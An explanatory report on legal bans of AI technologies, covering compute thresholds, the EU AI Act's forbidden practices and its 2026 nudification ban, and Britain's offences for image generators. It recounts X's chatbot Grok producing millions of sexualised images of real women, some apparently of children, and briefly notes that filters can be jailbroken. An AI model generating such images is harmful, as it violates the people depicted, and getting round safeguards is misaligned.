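# Banning dangerous AI technologies: what prohibitions can reach and what enforcing them costs in privacy

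## What a ban can forbid and how each kind is enforced

A ban on a technology is a legal rule that forbids people to do something with it. Governments have banned weapons, drugs and chemicals for generations, but bans on artificial intelligence (AI) are much newer. In 2019, San Francisco became the first American city to ban its own officials from using facial recognition, according to the free-expression campaign group ARTICLE 19 (2024). The following sections cover later bans and proposals, from the European Union's list of forbidden AI practices to draft laws against superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at all cognitive tasks.

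A legislature can forbid building a technology, supplying it, possessing copies of it or using it, and it can forbid any of these acts without forbidding the others. How a state enforces a ban depends heavily on which act the law forbids, because the police need quite different evidence for each.

### Four acts, one program

A hypothetical program called Parrot learns a voice from thirty seconds of recording and then reads any text aloud in it. Parrot would be useful both to someone about to lose their speech to an illness and to a fraudster who phones pensioners and pretends to be a grandchild.

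A development ban would forbid engineers from building or training Parrot, and might also cover research towards it. A supply ban would forbid anyone from selling it, giving it away or putting it online. A possession ban would make it an offence just to have a copy. A use ban would let people have a copy but forbid particular uses, such as imitating someone without their consent.

Suppose a country adopts only the supply ban and the use ban, and Maria downloaded the voice-cloning program Parrot years ago. She may keep it and use it to store her own voice before a throat operation. If she sells a copy to a colleague, she breaks the supply ban, and if she uses it to imitate the colleague's voice, she breaks the use ban.

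Under the Council of Europe's Convention on Cybercrime, states criminalise certain hacking tools. The treaty's explanatory report distinguishes "distribution", which means actively forwarding a tool to others, from "making available", which covers posting it online and compiling links to it. The treaty covers possession in a separate clause and lets states require that a suspect hold several such tools before the offence applies, since the number helps to prove criminal intent.

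The American city bans vary just as much. ARTICLE 19 found that some also stop officials from using results from a third party's system, and that some cover donations as well as purchases. Companies give such systems to public bodies, sometimes as a trial, and a rule that covered only purchases would not apply to them. The organisation also warns that an exemption for criminal investigations can allow the technology again where mistakes do the most damage.

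### What a violation leaves behind

A ban on supply is usually the easiest kind to enforce, because customers have to be able to find the seller. The police can read the same advertisements, download pages and app-store listings as customers, and can buy a copy as evidence. The investigation doesn't intrude on anyone's privacy until the police obtain the list of buyers.

Larger AI development projects are generally easier to detect. Training one of the most capable models takes thousands of specialised chips and a lot of electricity, so chip makers and power companies can tell that a large project is under way. Adapting a small existing model at home may take only one good graphics card, with no sign of the work visible to outsiders.

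Enforcing a ban on possession means looking for evidence in people's most private places. Dubber (2001), in *Policing Possession*, a study of American criminal law, nonetheless calls possession offences easy to detect and prove, and figures from New York support this. The state had 153 such offences, and in 1998 they accounted for one in five of the prison or jail sentences that its courts handed out. But many of Dubber's examples concern guns and drugs, which are easy to detect because police can stop people and search them. According to Dubber, virtually every major search-and-seizure case before the US Supreme Court from 1968 to 2000 involved a possession offence in one way or another. A ban on possessing software would also lead to searches, but police would have to search a phone or a laptop, which also holds the owner's letters, photographs and medical records.

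How a use ban can be enforced depends largely on where the model runs. A hosted model runs on its provider's computers, so the provider can see each request, refuse it and keep a record. The Global Network Initiative's *Government Interventions in AI* reports police demands for chatbot logs in the United States and Britain. Anyone can download an open-weight model's trained parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, and run the model on their own machine, where nobody else sees the request. A violation is then discovered only if the output comes to light, typically when a victim hears the forged voice.

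| Forbidden act | Trace of a violation | Who can see it | Whose privacy enforcement touches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large-scale development | Chip orders, power use, cloud bills | Chip makers, cloud providers, staff | A few companies, mostly their trade secrets |
| Development at home | Files on one machine | Nobody, short of a search | The developer's home and devices |
| Supply | Adverts, download pages, payments | Anyone who looks; app stores; payment firms | The seller, then perhaps the buyers |
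| Possession | A file | Nobody, short of a search | The holder, and other people with data on the device |
| Use of a hosted model | Requests and replies in the logs | The provider; police who obtain the logs | Every user whose requests the provider checks |
| Use on one's own machine | The output, if it leaves the machine | The victim; a platform that carries the output | The suspect, or all users if the platform scans |

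Regulators therefore look for a chokepoint, a stage with so few actors that the state can enforce a rule without watching everyone. Training is the obvious candidate. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) argues that only a few companies can do the largest training runs, and only once or twice a year.

*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) examines the later stage, when people run the finished model and it is much harder to enforce a ban. A cloud company can identify a customer who rents a cluster of machines for a long job. It has far more trouble identifying who is behind many small automated requests, and checking each request affects the user's privacy in a way that checking a training run does not. Ansari reviewed twenty ways to monitor, verify or control running models, and fifteen rest on technology already in commercial use. None is adequate against a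 capable state that runs the model itself. The ratings cover commercial providers, so they are of little help in judging control over a model on somebody's own hardware. Once thousands of people have copied the weights, a rule for cloud companies applies only to those who still rent machines from them.

### Moratoria, licences and blacklists

Packin and Jabotinsky, in *Blacklisting or Banning Technologies That Scare Us*, complain that people use "ban" and "blacklist" interchangeably. They define a ban as a legal prohibition, usually in legislation or an executive order, that aims to stop all activity connected with the forbidden thing. A blacklist names people, companies or countries that a regulator considers undesirable, usually because they have broken a rule. It works partly by damaging their reputations, so that banks and business partners avoid them. A ban on Parrot would bind everyone,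 while a blacklist would name the firm behind it and a rival could go on selling much the same program.

The distinction is not sharp. In 2022 the US Treasury blacklisted Tornado Cash, a program that obscures the trail of cryptocurrency payments. The listing made it illegal for Americans to use the program, so it was in effect a use ban. But the code kept running and, by one report that Packin and Jabotinsky cite, processed over $2 million the next day. Someone also used it to send unsolicited small sums to celebrities, who for a while risked prosecution. Any ban on possessing something digital has to account for people who received it without choosing to.

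A moratorium is a temporary halt that, according to ARTICLE 19, gives a society time to debate a technology's effects and whether safeguards are adequate. While it lasts, the police enforce it the same way they would a ban. But the name doesn't reliably indicate how long a rule will last. Italy's ban on OpenAI's chatbot, ChatGPT, lasted a few weeks, and the ban in New York City's schools lasted about four months.

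A licensing system forbids an activity to everyone except approved licence holders. The 2025 proposal for domestic frontier AI regulation comes close to this. Only developers who submit to oversight could train potentially risky systems, and access to the newest chips could depend on taking part. Licence holders hand over information in exchange for permission, so much of the intrusion falls on firms that have agreed to it. The state still has to find unlicensed developers, which requires the same evidence as enforcing a plain ban.

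### Defining the forbidden thing

A law against Parrot also has to define what counts as Parrot. The definition can use the tool's intended purpose, what it can do, or some technical measurement.

A ban based on a tool's purpose is hard to apply to dual-use tools, which have both lawful and harmful uses. For example, a firm may test its own defences with a program that breaks into computers. According to the Council of Europe, the drafters of the cybercrime convention considered covering only tools designed exclusively for crime, but rejected this because prosecutors could hardly ever prove it. They also rejected covering every tool, which would have left only the suspect's intent to separate a crime from ordinary business. They settled on tools "designed or adapted primarily" for an offence, also required an intent to commit one, and exempted authorised testing. They knew this compromise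 would let most dual-use tools through. Parrot's makers could design and sell it as a medical aid, regardless of who bought it. A general-purpose model can draft a love letter or a computer virus, so it has no primary purpose for a court to find.

Defining banned systems by capability targets the danger more directly, but somebody has to measure the capability, and experts have not agreed on a standard. *A Frugal AI Framework for India* (2026) lists rival definitions of "frontier AI", including one based on comparison with the most advanced models of the day and another based on whether a model could pose severe risks to public safety. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) uses a relative definition, covering systems no more than a year behind the state of the art on a broad set of tests. That is sensible for deciding whom to audit but would be odd in a ban, since a dangerous model would become lawful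 merely because better ones had appeared. A fixed standard avoids this problem. But testers can only examine a model that already exists, which is late for a ban on development, and they may miss abilities that a determined user later draws out.

Large developers set capability thresholds for themselves. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) notes that regulators have instead used a proxy, the amount of computation used in training. It is measured in FLOP, each of which is a single arithmetic operation. A common rule of thumb estimates the total by multiplying the number of parameters by the number of words or word fragments in the training text, and then by six. A model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion fragments would need about 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, just under 10²⁵, the level above which the European Union's AI Act presumes "systemic risk". An American executive order,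 since revoked, set a reporting threshold at 10²⁶.

Compute thresholds are appealing, according to *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), because developers can calculate a model's training compute before training starts and outsiders can in principle check the figure. But existing regimes rely on the companies' own figures and have no independent technical means of verifying them, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) describes thresholds in general as "pragmatic compromises" between what deserves scrutiny and what regulators can measure.

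A fixed compute threshold covers more models as training runs grow. In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, Kumar and Manning (2025) forecast that between 103 and 306 models will exceed the European threshold by the end of 2028, and many of those will presumably be unremarkable by then. Cohere, an AI developer with an obvious interest in the matter, objects in *The Limits of Thresholds* that models above a threshold may pose no greater risk than models below it.

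The evidence that such lines catch too little is stronger. Ansari lists four ways to reach frontier capability while staying below the line: fine-tune a smaller model, reuse components of existing ones, expand a model, or use more computation when the model runs. With the last method, a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP might match one trained with 10²⁶. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* adds that training in step-by-step reasoning has improved capability a lot with relatively little computation, so total training computation becomes a worse guide to capability as that kind of training grows.

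A leading developer's own figures now support them. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, disclosed in December 2026 that most of the Claude models the company released that year used less than 10²⁶ FLOP, including some that advanced the frontier, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report. Anthropic now recommends a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. McCandlish expects the lower threshold to burden Anthropic more than most of its rivals, which makes his disclosure easier to believe, though the disclosure also advertises the company's efficiency.

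A different measurement might not work better. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed voluntary limits based partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how well a raw model predicts text. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, points out that pretraining loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which models learn to solve science problems and write code. Two models with the same loss could therefore differ considerably in ability.

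Misplacing the threshold matters more in a ban than in a reporting rule. If a harmless model falls above the threshold, a reporting rule only requires its developer to file some paperwork, but a ban forbids anyone to build it.

### Recognising forbidden files

Where a law forbids certain content, platforms mostly use software to find it. Hash matching computes a short fingerprint, or hash, from each file and compares it with the hashes of files that investigators have already identified as illegal, such as child sexual abuse material (CSAM). Some versions can still match a photograph after it has been resized or slightly edited. A match is strong evidence, and the platform learns very little about files that don't match. But hash matching cannot find new images, such as those an image generator produces each time it is used.

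A classifier estimates from a file's content whether it belongs to a forbidden category, so it can catch material that nobody has seen before. But when forbidden material is rare, wrong flags far outnumber correct ones. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one image in 100,000 on a service is illegal, and that a classifier catches 90% of those and wrongly flags one in 1,000 of the rest. Out of 100 million images, it would flag 900 illegal ones and about 100,000 innocent ones. Fewer than one flag in a hundred would be correct, and someone would have to look through other people's private pictures to find out which.

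### Warrants, the home and proportionality

Privacy law limits how far a state may go to find violations of a ban. In the United States, the Fourth Amendment protects people, their houses and their papers against unreasonable searches. Police normally need a warrant to search a home. A judge issues the warrant on probable cause, and it must name the place to search and the things to seize. Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights protects private life, the home and correspondence. Both texts specifically mention the home, which matters because enforcing a ban on possession tends to involve searching homes. American courts have traditionally given weaker protection to records that a customer has handed to a company, although the Supreme Court has narrowed that exception for some digital data. Police may therefore be able to get a user's chatbot conversations more easily from the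 provider's logs than from the user's laptop.

Warrants require a suspect, so they don't suit a system that scans every message. European courts instead test such measures for proportionality, which means that an intrusion on a right must serve a legitimate aim and go no further than that aim requires. Judges ask whether a less intrusive measure would work about as well, and whether the gain justifies the loss. Proportionality can also support a ban. ARTICLE 19 reports that campaigners against facial recognition base their case largely on the disproportionate risk that the technology itself poses to human rights.

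The state might order app stores to remove Parrot, which would affect only a handful of sellers. Or it might require telephone companies to screen every call for synthetic speech. Screening could well catch more fraud, but it would mean listening in on everyone who owns a telephone, and the government would have to show a court why the order to the app stores was not enough.

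## The European Union's list of forbidden AI practices

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, mostly regulates AI systems that people may lawfully sell and use, but its Article 5 bans a short list of practices outright. Eight have been illegal since 2 February 2025. In 2026 the EU added two more bans, which took effect on 2 December and cover software that generates sexual images of children, or of real people without their consent.

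Most of the prohibitions in Article 5 apply to both supplying and using an AI system. They forbid "placing on the market", which means supplying a system commercially in the EU for the first time. They also forbid using a system and "putting into service", which covers handing a system to its first user or starting to run it oneself. The Act calls the company that supplies a system under its own name the provider. A deployer is anyone who uses a system, except in a personal, non-professional activity.

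The list does not prohibit possessing a forbidden system. It does not generally ban developing one either, because the Act exempts research and testing before a system goes on the market. A firm could train a forbidden system and keep it on a hard drive for years without breaching Article 5.

### The eight original prohibitions

| Practice | What Article 5 forbids | Main exceptions |
|---|---|---|
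| Manipulation | Subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques that distort people's decisions and cause significant harm, or probably will | None listed |
| Exploiting vulnerability | Taking advantage of someone's age, disability or social or economic situation, with the same kind of harm | None listed |
| Social scoring | Rating people on their behaviour or character, then treating them badly in unrelated settings or out of proportion to what they did | None listed |
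| Crime prediction | Predicting that a person will offend solely from profiling or personality traits | Support for a human assessment that already rests on facts |
| Face scraping | Building or expanding facial recognition databases by untargeted collection from the internet or CCTV | None listed |
| Emotion recognition | Inferring people's emotions at work or in education | Medical or safety reasons |
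| Biometric categorisation | Deducing race, political opinions, union membership, religion or sexuality from biometric data | Labelling of lawfully acquired datasets; some police work |
| Live facial recognition | Police use in public places in real time | Three purposes, under conditions |

Six of the eight banned practices involve systems that watch, sort or score people, so the ban itself protects privacy, though incompletely. EDRi's *The AI Omnibus* (2026), a joint paper by the European Digital Rights network and eight other groups, objects that police and migration authorities may still use emotion recognition and that the exception for health and safety is opaque. The Act also excludes systems that states use exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, where some of the most intrusive surveillance happens.

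The rule on live facial recognition is the longest. Article 5 restricts only how the police use the software, so companies may still sell it. Officers may identify people in public places in real time only where this is strictly necessary for one of three purposes. The first is to look for particular victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation, or for missing people. The second is to act against a specific and imminent threat to life, or a genuine threat of a terrorist attack. The third is to find a suspect in one of sixteen kinds of serious crime, including murder, rape and armed robbery, if the offence carries a maximum sentence of at least four years.

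Even for those purposes, the police can use the technology only in a country that has passed a law to allow it. They must assess the effect on fundamental rights, register the system in an EU database and get approval from a court or an independent authority for each use. In an emergency they can start first and apply within 24 hours, but if approval is refused, they must stop immediately and delete everything they collected. They must also report each use to two regulators. No authority may use a match alone as the basis for a decision that harms someone.

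All this applies only to live identification. If officers record the crowd and search the footage the next day, the ban does not apply, but the Act's rules for "high-risk" systems do. Those rules were due to start in August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the amendment that added the two new prohibitions, postponed them to December 2027 for biometric systems. Until then, the AI Act itself does little to restrict facial recognition on recorded footage, although data protection law still covers it.

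The ban on predictive policing covers predictions that a person will commit a crime when they are based "solely" on profiling. A police force may not, for example, use a program that rates a man likely to commit burglary from his age, address and debts. If a witness has already placed him at a burgled house, the force may use software to help an officer assess whether he was involved. Cases between these two are open to argument, since a force might add an old conviction to the profile and claim that the score no longer rests on profiling alone. Forecasts about places are mostly outside the ban, because it protects individuals from predictions about themselves. Software that predicts which streets will see burglaries next week can therefore remain lawful, even though it affects who gets stopped there.

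The ban on face scraping also applies only to "untargeted" scraping. It covers a company that copies every face it can find, but not an investigator who searches the web for pictures of one missing girl. Article 5 forbids supplying or using a tool that builds a database through untargeted scraping, but it does not forbid merely holding a database built in earlier years. The Dutch regulator had already fined the best-known scraper, the American company Clearview AI, €30.5 million under European data protection law in 2024. Clearview replied that it had no place of business in the EU and that the law did not apply to it. A new prohibition does not solve the problem of enforcing EU law against a foreign company that denies the law applies to it.

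### The Grok scandal and the 2026 amendment

In late December 2025, users of the social network X discovered that its built-in chatbot, Grok, would edit photographs that other people had posted. Many asked it to undress women or put them in bikinis, and Grok published the results in replies that anyone, including the women, could see. Some of the pictures showed children. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok had produced about three million sexualised images in eleven days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. Grok's developer, xAI, first limited the feature on X to paying users. In mid-January X announced that it had blocked edits that put real people in revealing clothing. On 26 January the European Commission, the EU's executive, opened an investigation into X under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online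 platforms.

The European Commission told a member of the European Parliament that the AI Act's existing prohibitions did not cover sexual deepfakes, meaning realistic fake sexual images of real people (Bertuzzi, *AI Act's bans, high-risk use cases first review expected in April*, 2026). But the EU was already amending the Act through the Digital Omnibus on AI, which the Commission had proposed in November 2025, mainly to delay and simplify obligations. The proposal contained no ban on nudification tools, according to the law firm Cuatrecasas (*Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, 2026). The Council, which represents the member states' governments, and the Parliament each added one in March 2026.

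Spain had pressed for the ban in the Council, and the Council of the European Union's *MS comments on the second Presidency compromise text* (2026) records the reactions of some other governments, none of which defended the tools. Belgium backed the aim because it wanted protection before the harm occurs, but did not want the ban to delay the rest of the package. Ireland was in favour and asked for careful drafting. Slovenia supported Spain but warned against duplicating existing laws on such content. Finland opposed the ban, arguing that new prohibitions would make the negotiations slower and less predictable when companies needed to know well before August 2026 which obligations would apply to them.

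Article 112 of the Act provides for a regular review of the list, with public consultation. EDRi and its allies objected that legislators had bypassed this review to insert a popular ban into a package that weakened other safeguards. The complaint about procedure is fair, but the review came too late to be much of an alternative. The Commission missed its August 2025 deadline, and its *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* did not appear until May 2026. The report identified a possible gap that legislators had already agreed to fill.

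There was also a good reason for a rule on tools. AlgorithmWatch's *Perspectives on Article 5 AI Omnibus* (2026) strongly supported the addition in April, arguing that existing law mainly dealt with how such images spread on platforms. Platforms can remove a picture only after somebody has made it, and usually after the victim has found it. AlgorithmWatch still signed EDRi's critical paper two months later, which suggests that it objected more to the drafting and procedure than to the idea.

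### What triggers the new bans

The first new prohibition covers realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of that person in sexually explicit activity, without their explicit consent. The second covers child sexual abuse material (CSAM), including wholly synthetic material. Both forbid supply and use, but what counts as a violation differs for providers and deployers.

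A provider breaks the rule if the system's intended purpose is to generate such material. It also breaks the rule if the material is "a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" that users can obtain without significant technical modification, and the system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards. A deployer breaks the rule only by using a system for the purpose of making the forbidden material. Someone who uses a badly protected image generator to make holiday posters, or who gets a forbidden picture by accident, does not break it.

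The definition of intimate material is fairly narrow. It leaves out cartoons, pictures of people who do not exist and realistic pictures that show no intimate parts. The drafters wanted to avoid banning clothes-fitting apps and ordinary art, but the last exclusion also leaves out part of the Grok scandal that prompted the ban, in which many users had asked for pictures of people in bikinis. A fake photograph of a colleague in a bikini can be humiliating, yet a tool that makes only such pictures would not breach the new rule on intimate images.

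A dedicated nudification app is the easy case because its whole purpose is to undress people. Köver (2026), in *Wie die EU sexualisierte Deepfakes eindämmen will*, reports that customers of such services need only an email address and an ordinary portrait, and that the first few pictures are free. The operator can stay within the law only by ensuring that the person pictured has agreed. The amendment's recitals, the explanatory passages before the legal text, call for "reliable collection and demonstration of consent". A box that the customer ticks can hardly meet that standard, but real proof would require the service to keep records linking identifiable people to naked pictures of themselves, and a leak would be disastrous for those people.

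A general image model falls under the second trigger. Its provider has to show that its safeguards work, and the recitals suggest filtering training data, training the model to refuse, checking prompts and pictures, and detecting abuse. The legal text requires safeguards that "reliably prevent" the material, while under the recitals, measures that sufficiently reduce its likelihood would be enough. That difference could decide a case, since determined users occasionally get past almost any filter. EDRi fears that companies will respond by blocking too much, including sexual health information and lawful adult content, and insists that a provider should not be liable merely because somebody can jailbreak its system (trick it into ignoring its restrictions). The final text's test of reasonable safeguards partly addresses this worry, but a cautious company will probably still block more than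 the law requires.

The recitals expressly protect security researchers who test whether a system can produce CSAM, where national law gives them a defence. They don't extend this protection to researchers who test for intimate images of adults, though those researchers can use the face of an invented person.

The rule is less clear for open-weight models. Article 5 covers AI systems, and the Act treats a bare model as a component of a system, so a company that publishes only the weights may be outside this rule. If it publishes a complete program, it has to build in safeguards, which users may then remove in an afternoon. It is unclear whether that counts as "significant technical modification". A hobbyist who shares an altered version free of charge may not be placing it on the market at all, because the Act's definition requires commercial activity. *Targeted and Ignored*, by Shultz, Heumann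 and colleagues (2026), called for the ban to cover the misuse of open-weight models, and this uncertainty is a good reason to say so explicitly. The Commission is taking comments on draft guidelines until 8 January 2027.

The ban does not cover private use at home. Article 2(10) of the Act exempts people who use AI in a purely personal, non-professional activity from the Act's obligations, and the definition of a deployer also excludes such use. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 amended Article 2 but left this exemption unchanged. A man who uploads his neighbour's photograph to a nudification site for personal use therefore does not breach Article 5, though the site does. If he runs an open-weight model on his own computer, Article 5 may not apply to anyone. The Commission's announcement that people are not allowed to use these systems in the EU is broader than the law.

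He may still commit a crime under other rules. National criminal law covers CSAM, and a 2024 EU directive requires member states, by June 2027, to criminalise making and then publishing fake sexual images of adults. Often neither covers pictures of an adult that never leave his computer. The EU has left national legislatures to decide whether to criminalise those, whereas Britain has chosen to create separate offences for image generators, including an offence of possessing them.

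### Fines, inspections and the first week

The maximum fine for a breach of Article 5 is €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. That is a serious threat to a company like xAI. For small and medium-sized companies, the maximum is whichever is lower, which makes it a modest business expense for some of the nudification sites that the ban most obviously targets. A site with a small staff and €2 million in annual revenue, for example, could be fined at most €140,000, which is less than a month's revenue. The amendment gave somewhat larger firms a similar concession for other breaches, but not for breaches of Article 5.

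Two kinds of regulator enforce the list. The AI Office, part of the Commission, has sole responsibility for most systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model, and for systems inside the largest online platforms and search engines. It would be responsible for Grok on X on at least the second ground. National authorities deal with nearly everyone else, including a small site that runs somebody else's model. If a national authority suspects a company that the AI Office supervises, it can ask the Office to act, and the Office has up to four months to say whether it will.

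The powers are mostly those of a trade inspector. Officials of the AI Office may enter an operator's business premises, copy its records, question its staff and seal rooms during the inspection. They can order a company to preserve documents and give access to its AI system. A company that refuses may have to pay up to 5% of its average daily turnover for each day of delay. Where national law requires a judge's permission for an inspection, the Office must get it, and the judge checks that the measures are neither arbitrary nor excessive. The Office may use the information it collects only to enforce the AI Act. Under the EU's general rules on product inspections, authorities can also buy a product under a false identity. As a last resort against a serious risk, they can order internet companies to restrict access to a website.

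Enforcement mainly means reading companies' records and testing their products, which doesn't require searching homes or private phones. The risk to privacy arises earlier, when a provider tries to comply. For hosted models, the recitals mention ways of tracking and reporting misuse within data protection law. A company that wants to prove its safeguards are adequate will be tempted to check every customer's prompts and pictures and keep the results, which raises some of the same difficulties as scanning private messages. The amendment doesn't require universal monitoring, but the state can achieve much of the same effect by making the provider responsible for the outcome.

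On the day the new bans took effect, the Commission demanded information under the Digital Services Act from Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta, according to its *EU ban on AI 'nudification' apps starts to apply*. It asked how they assess the risk from nudification tools and keep the tools from spreading through their services. These companies can limit access to the tools, and the Commission can question them without learning anything about the people who downloaded the apps. The demands do not open a case against the tools' makers or establish that anyone has broken Article 5.

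Meanwhile, *The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today* (Mantzarlis, 2026) reported a test by Mantzarlis and Benjamin Shultz, a co-author of *Targeted and Ignored*. Nine of the ten most popular nudification sites were still open to visitors from at least two EU countries. The researchers uploaded a realistic AI-generated picture of a woman to each of the ten. *EU Nudifier App Ban Takes Effect* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), citing *WIRED*, reports that eight sites removed clothing, six undressed the woman completely without charging, and the only safeguard was a box to tick.

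The test pictures were lawful because the woman in them did not exist. But a site that relies on a tick-box treats a photograph of a real person the same way, so the test is good evidence that the safeguards were missing. It is much weaker evidence about whether the ban will work, because regulators had had one day to enforce it.

The ten sites had over 38 million visits in October, more than six million of them from the EU, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI 'nudification' but apps still online* (2026). The one site that appeared to have gone was governed by Estonian law, and its legal footing inside the EU may help explain why. Some national regulators were not ready. Ireland, where Google and Meta have their European headquarters, had set up its AI office only five months earlier. Austria had not named a responsible authority, according to Grüne's *9 von 10 der größten Nudify-Plattformen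 trotz EU-Verbot weiter online* (2026), a press release from the country's Green party, whose European allies had commissioned the research.

Shultz and colleagues had argued in October that the EU should hold app stores, payment firms, web hosts and domain registrars accountable for the sites they serve, because many of the sites' operators are small and offshore. For evidence, they searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament. They found 46 women, about one in six of the female members, and four men "depicted in or associated with" deepfake pornography. But only eight members, all women, appeared in fake sexual images that were still online. Another 22 appeared on "gateway" sites, which place a link to a nudification tool beside a politician's portrait and biography. These sites do not generate images themselves, so Article 5 does not obviously cover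 them.

Article 5 protects the European market, and EDRi points out that companies based in the EU may still develop systems they cannot sell there and export them. This applies to the older prohibitions as well. A European firm that sells software for inferring workers' emotions can keep its customers outside the EU. On the same reading, the operator of a nudification site in Vienna could block European visitors and keep serving everyone else without breaching Article 5.

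## Britain's separate rules on possessing and supplying image generators

Britain's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* makes it a crime to build a nudification tool, wherever its customers live. A site in Manchester therefore can't comply by turning British visitors away, whereas a site in Vienna may be able to stay within the EU's rules by turning away Europeans. A British citizen or company that builds such a tool abroad commits the same offence. Offenders can also go to prison, while the EU relies on fines.

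The Act treats two kinds of image generator differently. Section 72 forbids people to make, adapt, possess, supply or offer things made for producing child sexual abuse (CSA) images. Section 99 forbids the same acts, except possession, for tools that produce fake intimate images of adults. Merely having a nudification program on a laptop is therefore not an offence.

According to the government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026: child sexual abuse material factsheet* (2026), a 1978 law already makes it illegal to create child sexual abuse images with AI, but doesn't cover the specialised models that offenders use and sell to each other. For images of adults, the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 (Commencement No. 5) Regulations 2026* brought into force a new offence of creating a fake intimate image of someone without consent, or asking someone else to create one. The offence took effect on 6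 February 2026, three weeks after a minister signed the regulations in the middle of the Grok scandal. It applies even if the image is never published, so unlike the EU's AI Act, it covers a man who makes a fake nude of his neighbour for his own use.

Section 99 has been in force since 29 June 2026. A minister chooses when Section 72 takes effect, and the official text of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* still listed it as not in force on 25 August. It may have started since, because the government is bringing the Act into force in stages.

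### Tests and defences

| | CSA image-generators (section 72) | Nudification tools (section 99) |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidden acts | Making, adapting, possessing, supplying, offering | Making, adapting, supplying, offering |
| Test | Somebody made or adapted the thing "for use for" creating CSA images or helping to create them | A reasonable person would consider that the accused made or supplied the thing for use as a generator of fake intimate images |
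| Lack of knowledge | A defence to possessing, supplying or offering, if the person had no cause for suspicion either | No separate defence |
| Unrequested receipt | A defence to possession, if the person did not keep the thing for an unreasonable time | Unnecessary, since possession is lawful |
| All reasonable steps | No such defence | A defence, if the steps were meant to prevent use without consent |
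| Crime prevention | A defence; the intelligence agencies and Ofcom, the communications regulator, have their own | The same |
| Internet providers | Exempt for carrying data, and for hosting a user's file until they know what it is | The same |
| Authorised testing | Ministers may create a defence | Not on the list of offences that the defence can cover |
| Maximum sentence | Five years | Three years |

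The accused has to prove any of these defences. This matters most for possession because, unlike a photograph, an AI model is a file of numbers, and its owner can't tell what it produces by looking at it. If a hobbyist downloaded forty image models from a sharing site and one with a bland name turned out to be a CSA image-generator, he would have to show that he neither knew this nor had any cause to suspect it.

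Under another part of the Act, a person accused of deterring someone from reporting child abuse only has to raise some evidence for a defence, and the prosecution must then disprove it. Section 72 has no such provision, although British courts have sometimes read one into other statutes to protect the presumption of innocence. There is a case for making a model's owner prove the defence, since only the owner knows what he knew, but it puts a real burden on people who collect models in bulk.

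The defence for unrequested files requires that the recipient not keep them for "an unreasonable time", but the Act doesn't say how long that is. Many phones automatically save and back up incoming attachments, so a recipient could delete the message and still have two copies of the file. A court would then have to decide whether the recipient had kept it.

The offence covers tools for making fake intimate pictures whether or not the people shown have agreed to it. Section 99 offers a defence that suits a tool with some lawful customers. The maker must prove that it took "all reasonable steps" to prevent use without consent. The EU's test of reasonable and adequate safeguards is similar, but the British wording looks stricter because a company that skips one obvious precaution fails the test, even if it took many others.

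Neither section obliges a website to search the files its users upload. A host commits no offence until it knows it is storing a forbidden generator, and it must then remove the file promptly. This protects users' privacy but makes enforcement depend on complaints and police officers who look for such files.

Safety testing needs its own rule because a developer who tests whether a model will produce abuse images commits a crime if it does. Section 111 lets ministers create a defence for testers they authorise. They can attach conditions, make it an offence to break them, and charge fees. Researchers without authorisation would have to rely on the crime-prevention defence without knowing whether a court would accept it, which would make it hard to plan a study.

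The list of offences the testing defence can cover includes section 72 and creating a fake intimate image, but not section 99. This omission probably does little harm, because a tester may lawfully possess a nudification tool and the defence can cover the pictures he makes with it. Passing a copy to a colleague is riskier because that is supply, though ministers could add section 99 to the list by regulation.

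Both offences apply to companies as well as individuals, according to the law firm Osborne Clarke's *Tandem laws expand UK online safety regime with new duties* (2026). A director who consents to or connives at the offence is personally guilty, and a prison sentence of twelve months or more puts the offender on the sex offenders' register. These penalties are a far greater threat to the owner of a small nudification site than the EU's fine, but only if the police can arrest him, and many of these sites are run from overseas. The Home Office did not publish its page of guidance for police officers on section 99, *Making or supplying purported intimate image generators* (2026), until 15 October, three and a half months after the offence took effect.

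### Why only one of the tools is illegal to own

Lord Hanson, a Home Office minister, introduced the final wording of section 72 in the House of Lords on 2 March 2026. He described the changes as minor drafting in a speech that Parallel Parliament republishes from the official record. He gave no reason for making it a crime to possess one kind of generator but not the other, so the reason has to be inferred from the law.

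The most likely explanation is that Parliament based the rules for tools on the rules for images. In Britain it is a crime to possess an indecent photograph of a child, or even a pornographic drawing of one. For fake intimate images of adults, the offences cover creating, requesting and sharing them.

There are also better reasons than consistency. An adult can agree to appear in a fake intimate picture, or make one of herself, so a nudification tool has some lawful uses, whereas a CSA image-generator has none outside police work and safety testing. The generator's existence may also harm a particular child. The government's factsheet mentions an anonymous web page with links to models that reproduced the likenesses of 128 named victims of abuse. A victim has good reason to want nobody to own such a model, even if the owner never runs it.

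Lawful uses alone cannot explain the difference, though, because the same Act bans possessing another dual-use tool. It prohibits possessing or supplying "SIM farms" without a legitimate purpose, according to *Crime and Policing Act 2026: overarching factsheet* (2026). These devices hold many SIM cards, and fraudsters use them to send scam messages in bulk. Parliament could have applied the same rule to nudification tools.

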